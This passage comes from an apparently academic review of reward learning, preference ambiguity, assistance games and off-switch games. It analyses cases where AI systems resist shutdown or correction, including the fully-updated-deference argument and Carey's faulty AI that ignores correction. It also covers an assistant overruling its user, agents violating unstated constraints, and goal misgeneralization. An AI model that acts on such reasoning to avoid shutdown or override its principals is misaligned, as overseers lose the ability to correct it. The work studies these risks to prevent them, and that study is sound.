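In a simpler example, a demonstrator chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 2 with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. The risky action has an expected reward of 1.8 + 0.1C. If the demonstrator always chooses the safe action, we can infer only that C is at most −8.

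In deployment, the system can again choose a sure 1, or it can choose a new option that pays 3 with probability 0.999 and C with probability 0.001. The new option has an expected value of 2.997 + 0.001C, which is more than 1 if C is above −1,997. All the values of C in the table fit a demonstrator who never takes the risk, but some favor the new option and others favor the sure 1.

| C | Value of the old risky action | How often a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it (β = 1) | Value of the new option | Decision |
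|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.99 | Take it |
| −100 | −8.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.90 | Take it |
| −1,000 | −98.2 | 8 in 10⁴⁴ | 2.00 | Take it |
| −10,000 | −998.2 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | −7.00 | Refuse |

If C is really −10,000 but the system has inferred −1,000, it loses about 8 on average, compared with the old option, each time it takes the new one. But 999 times in 1,000 it gets 3 instead of 1, so its early results will probably look good.

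Noisy choice reveals a lot about ordinary preferences but helps little here, because the mistakes soon become too rare to observe, as the third column shows. If C is −1,000, an observer would have to watch about 10⁴³ choices to expect to see one risky choice. A million safe choices in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that C is below about −135, but not whether it is above or below −1,997.

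For the same reason, the guarantee in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives practically no protection against a wrong estimate of C. It puts little weight on errors that barely affect the demonstrator's behaviour, and at C = −1,000 the weight on an error in C is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

A clumsier demonstrator would be more informative. With β = 0.01 and C = −1,000, the demonstrator takes the risky action 27 per cent of the time, often enough for an observer to estimate C. But it also causes the disaster on nearly 3 per cent of occasions.

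A safer source of evidence is a choice in which the odds make the two options almost equally good. If an optimal demonstrator had faced the new option, that one decision would have shown whether C is above or below −1,997. Amin and Singh use the same idea when they adjust a gamble until the agent is indifferent. People face some gambles like this, such as accepting a small risk of death to drive to work. But nobody can ethically offer real gambles on the worst disasters. People also often misjudge tiny probabilities, so an observer would need a good model of that bias.

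### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A system that can recognise when it has no evidence about an outcome can avoid that outcome without knowing how bad it is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass. She writes a reward for those terrains and forgets that the robot might meet lava.

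Their robot does not take the written reward literally. It treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and assumes that

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training),

where the true return is what a robot following the written reward would achieve on the training maps. Since these maps contain no lava, a true reward that penalises lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It then samples rewards that Alice might have meant and plans for the worst of them.

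One version of the calculation treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, so researchers can use the same approach with inverse reinforcement learning.

The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered the lava. In the easy version, the robot could directly sense each type of terrain. In the hard version, it received 50 measurements whose values depended on the terrain, but it had no dedicated lava detector. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the easy version, and did nearly as well in the hard version when Alice had fitted the reward directly to the raw measurements. It did worse when Alice had first trained a classifier to label everything as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

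The researchers acknowledge two main limitations of the method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". The robot can also consider only rewards that its designers allowed for. If it sees terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, and its reward must be a weighted sum of the three, there may be no reward that penalises lava and treats everything else correctly.

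The robot's decision about C also depends on which rewards its designers consider possible. If they allow for values down to −1,000, a robot that plans for the worst takes the new option, but if they allow for −10,000, it refuses. Robust choice over the feasible set depends on assumed bounds in the same way.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes a related rule for agents that learn from experts. The agent learns to assign lower values, at least on average, to actions in states the experts never visited than to the actions they demonstrated. This should discourage it from leaving the states they visited, but the rule only ranks the actions. Values of −10 and −10,000 both rank below everything the demonstrator chose, yet they lead to opposite decisions about the new option.

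### Putting a price on caution

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, also think that worst-case planning can be too cautious, since it might keep a self-driving car from ever joining a busy motorway. They think the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car that detects a strange object in the road should slow down or go round it, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a new floor pattern faces much less risk.

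Their method, BROIL, starts with a probability for each possible reward, based on the demonstrations, and chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases).

The worst cases are those that make up a fixed share of the probability, such as the worst 5 per cent. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the worst cases count, to 1, where only the overall average counts. Linear programming can find the best policy efficiently.

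Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much, and it did not cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. They drew 2,000 possible rewards and compared policies that gave different weights to the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. When they gave those outcomes no extra weight (λ = 1), the policy took the short cut. When they considered only those outcomes (λ = 0), the policy avoided red completely if they measured performance relative to the demonstrator's, but still crossed one red cell if they used total return, because white cells might have negative rewards too and a longer route would cross more of them.

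The method makes the trade-off explicit, but it still needs a probability for each possible disaster. Suppose a system assigns a 99 per cent probability to C being −100 and 1 per cent to C being −10,000. The new option is worth 2.80 on average and 0.92 in the worst 5 per cent of cases, while playing safe always gives 1. The system takes the new option if λ is above 0.04. If the probability of −10,000 rises to 5 per cent, λ must be above 0.85.

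Demonstrations can hardly improve these probabilities. A thousand safe choices raise the odds of −10,000 rather than −100 by only about a tenth, because a demonstrator would almost always choose the safe option in either case. The system's decision therefore depends mainly on what its designers believed beforehand. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions, but the extension needs the same probabilities.

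### Clues in the state of the world

People leave traces of what they have avoided. If a room where somebody has lived for years contains an unbroken vase in a narrow passage, that person has presumably been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this observation into an algorithm. The robot sees only the current state of the room. For each possible reward, it works out

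P(current state, given the reward) = Σ P(history, given the reward),

where the sum covers every history that ends in the current state. It assumes that the person behaved as an MCE demonstrator. If people who didn't care about vases would often have broken this one, then finding it intact is evidence that its owner cares.

The algorithm was tested in small simulated rooms, where a robot received an instruction that left something out. The robot using the algorithm was compared with one that followed the instruction literally, one that avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making states harder to reach.

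| What the robot had to do | Literal | Avoids changes | Keeps states reachable | Infers preferences from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples without an instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use up a battery to keep a train running, when told to | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| The same, without being told | No | No | No | Yes |
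| Walk round a vase far from the person's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for catastrophes. The person's route never went near the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not they cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where the person had started, it considered routes on which the vase would have been in the way, and it avoided the vase. The method can therefore detect harms that people had to take trouble to avoid, but not harms they were never likely to cause.

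Shah and colleagues give a more serious example. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so a robot using this method would not infer that they want it. The researchers think this failure matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

The method also reveals little about how bad a disaster would be. In the example with C, the risky action turns out well nine times in ten, so the absence of a disaster is weaker evidence than a record of the choices. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the algorithm's hand-built parts with learned ones and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. This makes the approach more practical, but a snapshot of a world that has never had a particular disaster still contains very little information about that disaster.

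### Asking about disasters that have not happened

A person can judge a disaster without living through it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies this in a method called ReQueST. ReQueST first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses the model to generate hypothetical sequences of events and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

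It looks for four kinds of imagined events: those on which several versions of its learned reward disagree, those unlike anything the user has labelled, those it currently rates highest, and those it rates lowest. The highest-rated events expose mistakes that it would otherwise exploit, and the lowest-rated ones provide examples of danger.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner opposite the trap, so it rarely went near the trap, but in deployment it started close by. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to labels for events the agent had experienced did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The users in these tests were simulated and always gave correct labels.

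Reddy and colleagues let the system generate hypothetical positions it could not have reached in training, which was essential in this test. In a car-racing game, however, keeping the hypothetical events realistic worked better. People can find unrealistic scenes hard to interpret, so they may have the most trouble answering questions about situations furthest from experience, where the dangers may lie.

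Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn how it worked, and another 10 hours judging clips the system generated. ReQueST's training caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those falls from the data and repeated the training, the agent was about as safe as before, so the system did not need recordings of falls. However, ReQueST's agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected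 all three.

These experiments are good evidence that a system can learn where a danger lies without anyone going there, but they do not show that it can learn how bad the danger is. In the first study, the designers chose the reward for "unsafe" in advance. In the second, contractors drew a curve between −1 and 1, so the worst possible disaster could score only −1. To learn about C, the system would have to ask about gambles, such as whether the user would accept a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster to get 3 instead of 1. One sincere and well-considered answer would settle that question, which even a million demonstrations could not do.

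### When people can say what they fear

People often state their preferences about such catastrophes without being asked. A system trained on human writing can learn that people dread nuclear war without anyone having to demonstrate one. This is probably the best reply to the argument from unvisited disasters, because that argument depends on the system having only behaviour to learn from.

*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with language instructions. A language model uses a person's instruction to decide which features of a scene are relevant, and the robot learns a reward that ignores the others. If the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it. The paper concludes that neither demonstrations nor language alone is enough for reliable reward learning.

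Verbal instructions can leave the size of C unclear. Taken literally, an instruction to avoid something "at all costs" forbids any action with the slightest chance of causing it. If the system reads the instruction less literally, it has to guess what risk the speaker would accept, which again requires estimating C.

A larger problem is how much people would have to say. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study systems that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes. If a designer sends the system a message of k bits, then

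k ≥ I(true reward; learned reward),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the learned reward reveals about the true one. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless this quantity is impractically large. The bits may come from comparisons, computer code or a written constitution. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which can be no higher than what the best policy chosen without any information would achieve.

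In Marklund and colleagues' model, the difficulty arises because a powerful system can bring about an enormous number of outcomes, most of them worth little to people, and a short message cannot describe them all. It does not require a disaster of unlimited size, since all rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theorem does not cover rules that forbid particular actions, or systems whose objectives people can revise later. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

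Instructions and imagined events both fail if nobody recognises the danger. Alice could have told the robot to avoid lava, but she forgot that there might be any. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own feedback in ways that people cannot recognise as harmful even when they see them.

The system can fall back on general caution about the unfamiliar when it faces a danger nobody has thought of. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent that reaches a state it did not know existed, gives that state a neutral starting value, and continues learning. This is reasonable if the agent can recover from a bad surprise, but not if it has caused a catastrophe.

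Liaw and Plaut (2025) study irreversible mistakes in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either follows a policy that works well in familiar conditions or does nothing, which gives a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that when every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no agent can learn to do well. The agent cannot safely find out whether acting is harmless, so it has to do nothing, even if acting would always have been good.

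Between these extremes, their agent can learn safely because they assume that similar situations have similar rewards. If acting has a reward of 1 in the most familiar situation, and that reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, then acting cannot do harm within half a unit of that situation. The agent can start within that range and explore further as it gathers evidence.

This assumption requires knowing how suddenly a disaster could arrive instead of knowing what the disaster is. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor has almost no intermediate states between a safe grip and a broken cup. Doing nothing must also be safe, which it is not for a car in fast traffic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) replaces inaction with a request to a human mentor, which helps only if the mentor can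 recognise the danger.

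## Whether an AI that knows its uncertainty can ask and defer

A system whose data fit many rewards can give each one a probability and ask people about the points where the rewards differ, rather than picking one reward or planning for the worst. On this view, ambiguity is tolerable if the system keeps track of it, and may even be useful, because an uncertain system has a reason to accept correction.

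### A reward that only one player knows

The idea rests on the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Let θ stand for what the person wants. Both players know the prior, the probability of each θ at the start. After each of the person's actions, the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

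P(θ, given the action) ∝ P(action, given θ) × P(θ).

Both players do better if the AI learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to watch and ask. A designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal.

The two-road example shows how much asking a question can help. The rewards (0, 8) and (9, −2) for the legs of the long road fit the same behaviour. If the journey now ends at M, going there gives 0 under the first and 9 under the second, while the short road gives 5 under both. An AI that considers them equally likely expects 4.5 from M, so it takes the short road and gets 5. If it first asks where the traveller would rather end up, it gets 5 in one case and 9 in the other, an average of 7, so asking raises the expected reward by 2. Asking which road the traveller used to take would add nothing, because the answer is the same under both rewards.

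People can also make their behaviour more informative. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two paperclips would be consistent with any θ above 0.5, so the robot would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each to show that θ is near 0.5, they lose 0.04 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

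*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that the players repeat many times. Over time, these methods achieve at least about 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable.

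### Why an uncertain AI might leave its off switch alone

An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the paper's model, the AI can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person approves the action only if U is positive, so deferring keeps the gains and avoids the losses. The paper proves that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be positive or negative.

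*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks her gain is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

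Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, perhaps because she is deceiving herself. Let G be the expected gain from the cases where the hotel is good for her, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Booking at once is worth G − L. If a share ε of answers are wrong, deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, which is better only if

ε < L / (G + L).

| Range of gains the assistant considers possible | Value of booking at once | Value of deferring, no wrong answers | Value of deferring, 5% wrong answers | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
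|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 0% |

The more confident the assistant is that the hotel is good for Alice, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate from her before overruling her. Overruling people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. But they warn that an AI will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it is underconfident.

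An AI may be willing to ask a question and still not defer to the answer. In the second row, if 2 per cent of answers are wrong, an assistant that may ask and then make its own decision has nothing to lose by asking, but it will book the hotel even if Alice says no. There is only about a 16 per cent chance that her refusal is a mistake, but the hotel would leave her 45 better off on average if it is, and only 5 worse off on average if it is not. Neth adds that an AI designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes may sometimes refuse even free information, because it might be misleading.

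An AI may also know something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The code suits either the old version of an operating system or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Only the person knows which version is installed. The two possibilities are equally likely in each case. Running code that matches the installed version gains 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one, while running code that doesn't match loses 5 on the old version and 1 on the new one.

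If the AI always asks, the person's best rule is to approve only on the new system, for an average gain of 1. The pair do better, gaining 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could decide correctly every time and gain 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the AI defer less often than no communication.

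### What happens when the AI has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the AI can find out what Alice wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. If the hotel assistant could work out Alice's exact gain from years of her messages, deciding alone would be worth 18, more than the 16.7 it gets by deferring to someone who is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

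Researchers at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, call the general objection the problem of fully updated deference. It runs as follows:

1. If human behaviour reveals what people want, an AI can do better by studying them and then acting than by handing over control.
2. Once it has learned all it can, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer. It maximises the average of the rewards that are still possible, exactly as if that average were a fixed goal.
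3. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on what it learns later.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) offers the related hypothesis that AI agents which keep updating on a supervisor's behaviour will come to agree with the supervisor's preferences and eventually lose their disposition to accept correction (corrigibility).

One reply is that if the AI has learned the right reward, people don't need to correct it. This is a good answer if the evidence eventually identifies everything that matters, but partial identifiability is a reason to doubt that it will. Two rewards that fit all the evidence equally well keep their prior relative probability, however much evidence the AI gathers.

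Suppose an AI's prior gives 60 per cent to (9, −2) and 40 per cent to (0, 8), and it can observe only trips on the old map. When the journey ends at M, the AI values going there at 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and prefers it to the short road, which is worth 5. If the true reward is (0, 8), the traveller gets 0 instead of 5. Observing another million trips would not have changed the AI's choice.

An uncertain AI also asks only about what it is unsure of. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about this dispute, describes an AI that is trying to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it has no reason to ask whether people want paperclips.

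### When every hypothesis makes the same mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this kind of failure with a small game. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on θ. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error that causes the AI to calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54 instead. The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is better either way, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the program is faulty and the true value is −50, which reduces the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

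Adding an off switch does not help if the AI decides whether to obey it. If the designers program the AI to always obey, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average, but the advantage disappears if the AI can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working AI shut down when it could have been useful, while one that makes the AI indifferent to shutdown fails if the AI can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch.

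A prior that covers more rewards does not solve this problem by itself. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, but a sign error shared by all of them would do as much harm as one shared by only two. Neth points out that the correct prior may be as hard to specify as the correct reward, even though assistance games were meant to spare designers that task. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfect, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but does not examine how this result depends on the prior.

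Checking the AI's predictions would catch some errors. Under an earlier proposal, the AI follows instructions for a while and then acts independently only if its model predicted those instructions well. But Carey describes an AI that registers a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial, and then performs the bad action every time. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the prior and the reward are wrong. Carey thinks designers could build one into an assistance game.

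### Answers that do not separate the possibilities

Even when the prior contains the true reward, a person may have no way to communicate it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. At a certain point, shape A requires a block at the side, while for shape B a block at the side or on top is equally good. If the robot gives shape A a probability of b and sees the person place a block at the side, the probability rises to at most

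2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, so the robot still builds shape B. The person can't prevent this, because a block on top would be even stronger evidence for B. Assuming the person is perfectly rational doesn't help either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling".

The person and the robot can overcome the limit if each considers how the other reasons. Someone who wants B and knows that the robot is watching should place the block on top, because that cannot be mistaken for A. A robot that expects this will interpret a block at the side as a request for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning leads to optimal cooperation in problems where each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others. However, if someone who wants B puts the block at the side without thinking about the robot, the robot will build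 A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that interprets people this way is still easier to steer than an ordinary IRL robot.

For some pairs of rewards, no signal can show which is correct. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares such pairs to general relativity and a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish the two theories, but this hardly matters, since an engineer would get the same predictions from either.

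Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, so that no evidence will ever change their relative probability, yet imply opposite actions. For example, a daily coffee drinker may like coffee, or may prefer to give it up but be unable to wake up without it. An AI that accepts the first account will buy them coffee, and one that accepts the second will help them stop. A reader's comment below the essay gives a more disturbing example. Someone who tried heroin would probably then behave as if they wanted it, so an AI could conclude that their present abstinence is a mistake.

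Asking the coffee drinker may help, because a person who says "I wish I could stop" is more likely to want to stop. But the AI can treat this answer as evidence only if it assumes that people usually tell the truth about such wishes. Answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards applies to them.

### Revising the reward before it is too late

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shah suggests that an AI could use an inferred reward to guide the help it gives now, check with people, and keep the reward only for a limited time. It should not optimise that reward into the distant future. Shah's reason is partly that people have not yet worked out what they would want in very different circumstances. For example, if people could copy themselves as software, the principle of one person, one vote would let someone decide an election by making millions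 of copies. An AI can learn little from people's behaviour today about what they would want to do about that.

Shah sees two difficulties with regularly revising an AI's reward. An AI that is maximising its current reward may try to prevent the revision, since a different reward would lead it to abandon its present aims. It may also start long-term plans that people cannot stop once they see the flaws. Suppose an AI can demolish a short road to improve a long one, which its current estimate of the reward values at 1. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a later revision will show the loss of the short road to be worth −10, demolition has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. An AI that counts possible revisions as evidence about what matters will therefore keep the road, while one that uses only its current estimate will demolish it. Shah considers it settled that nobody should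 optimise an inferred reward for ever, but regards the alternatives as open questions.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that when mistakes can be irreversible, an agent must in general either ask a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its risk approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result by showing that the agent's average reward also approaches the mentor's, even though the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment.

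These agents can safely stop asking because they learn what the mentor would do rather than what the mentor values. They avoid the ambiguity much as Abbeel and Ng's imitation method does, and they too may not do better than the person they learn from. The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. If situations vary along ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 4 million times as many steps.

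### Whether current AI agents ask in time

Experiments with language models test a more modest version of the proposal, in which a user leaves something out of a request. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information at different points in a task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a tool-use benchmark.

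| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Explaining the goal to an agent helped a great deal early on but not at all by the time the task was 70 per cent complete. Gulati and colleagues suggest this is because nearly every step depends on the goal, and agents cannot always undo their steps. On a set of software repairs, telling the agent about a missing constraint still helped after 90 per cent of the task, so their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is too strong.

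They also let three models from 2025 decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was unclear, the questions usually came too late to help much.

Newer models have a different weakness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, using four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools). Making the goal vague or leaving it out reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Doing the same to the constraints reduced it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would get much of the unfinished work done but prevent few of the violations. A likely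 reason is that an agent without a goal gets stuck, whereas an agent that is missing a constraint can finish the job without noticing. The missing constraint is closer to what worries alignment researchers, because the agent's instructions fit several sets of preferences and it acts on one of them without asking.

Training can improve the questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with instructions to ask either did so about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore reward a model for each question according to

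log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply),

and add a separate reward or penalty for deciding correctly whether to ask at all. The method needs the correct answer to every training question and a label that shows whether the question was ambiguous. Researchers can supply both for factual queries. To train a model in the same way to ask about a person's values, they would already have to know those values in the training cases.

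## Whether ambiguity in training shows up in trained AI systems

Most of the results so far concern an observer who infers a reward from data, but training a language model usually also involves using a reward to change the model's behavior. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of outputs, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each output a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which is the policy here, so that its outputs score highly. For tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, an automated grader can supply the score instead.

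Ambiguity can enter when a reward model is learned from comparisons and again when a policy is trained. Several reward models may fit the comparisons equally well but score new outputs differently. Several goals may also earn a policy the same scores in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so a policy can acquire the wrong goal even when its designers gave it exactly the right reward. "Goal" is shorthand here, since nobody writes a reward into the policy network and researchers have to infer its goal from what it does in new situations.

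Systems that look alike in training can diverge later for reasons other than these two kinds of ambiguity. Developers may have collected too little data or used wrong labels. The network may also have an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some rules more readily than others, and so learn the wrong rule even though the data favour the right one. In the strict sense used so far, a divergence counts as a case of partial identifiability only if it would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

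### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour.

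Langosco and colleagues compare this with the unidentifiability of rewards in IRL, and the comparison holds in one respect. Suppose one reward gives 10 for the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the end of the level. The same policies are best for both in every training level, so a million more levels of that sort would not distinguish them. Amin and Singh would call this ambiguity experimental, and their remedy of changing the environment works here too. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, even though it had little incentive to learn to look for it. An agent that always runs right still gets the coin in at least 98 per cent of the training levels, so learning to look for it can add at most 0.2 to an average reward of nearly 10.

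The comparison fails because the researchers knew the true reward. They wrote it themselves, and the game could calculate it correctly in any level. A planner with that reward would have gone to the coin wherever it was. The experiment is therefore evidence about the goals that trained systems acquire, not about whether people's behaviour determines a reward. The remedy would also be harder in value learning than the experiment suggests. The researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level, but designers who are still trying to learn what people value may not know which features to separate.

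IRL's ambiguity arises again when researchers try to infer which goal the agent has acquired. An agent that runs to the end of the level could have the goal of moving right or of reaching a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide between the two, and the results favoured moving right. They also found that the agent's actor, which chooses actions, had learned a direction, while its critic, which predicts future reward, had learned a location. An agent like this may not have a single goal to identify.

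In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well, so the network's inductive bias determined the choice, fairly consistently, and more training of the same kind could not have resolved the ambiguity. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such tendencies on a larger scale, with more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features drive which goal carries over. If that holds more widely, designers may be able to predict how a network will resolve an ambiguity that the training rewards leave open.

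Some results that look similar don't involve lasting ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. Going to the corner was no longer the best policy, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows how an agent can get past such a stage. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up and left, then to head for the corner and collect the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later to go straight to the cheese. A developer who stopped training at the middle stage would have had an agent with the wrong goal, but more of the same training corrected the goal, so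 the reward had not been ambiguous.

### Reward models that agree until a policy optimises them

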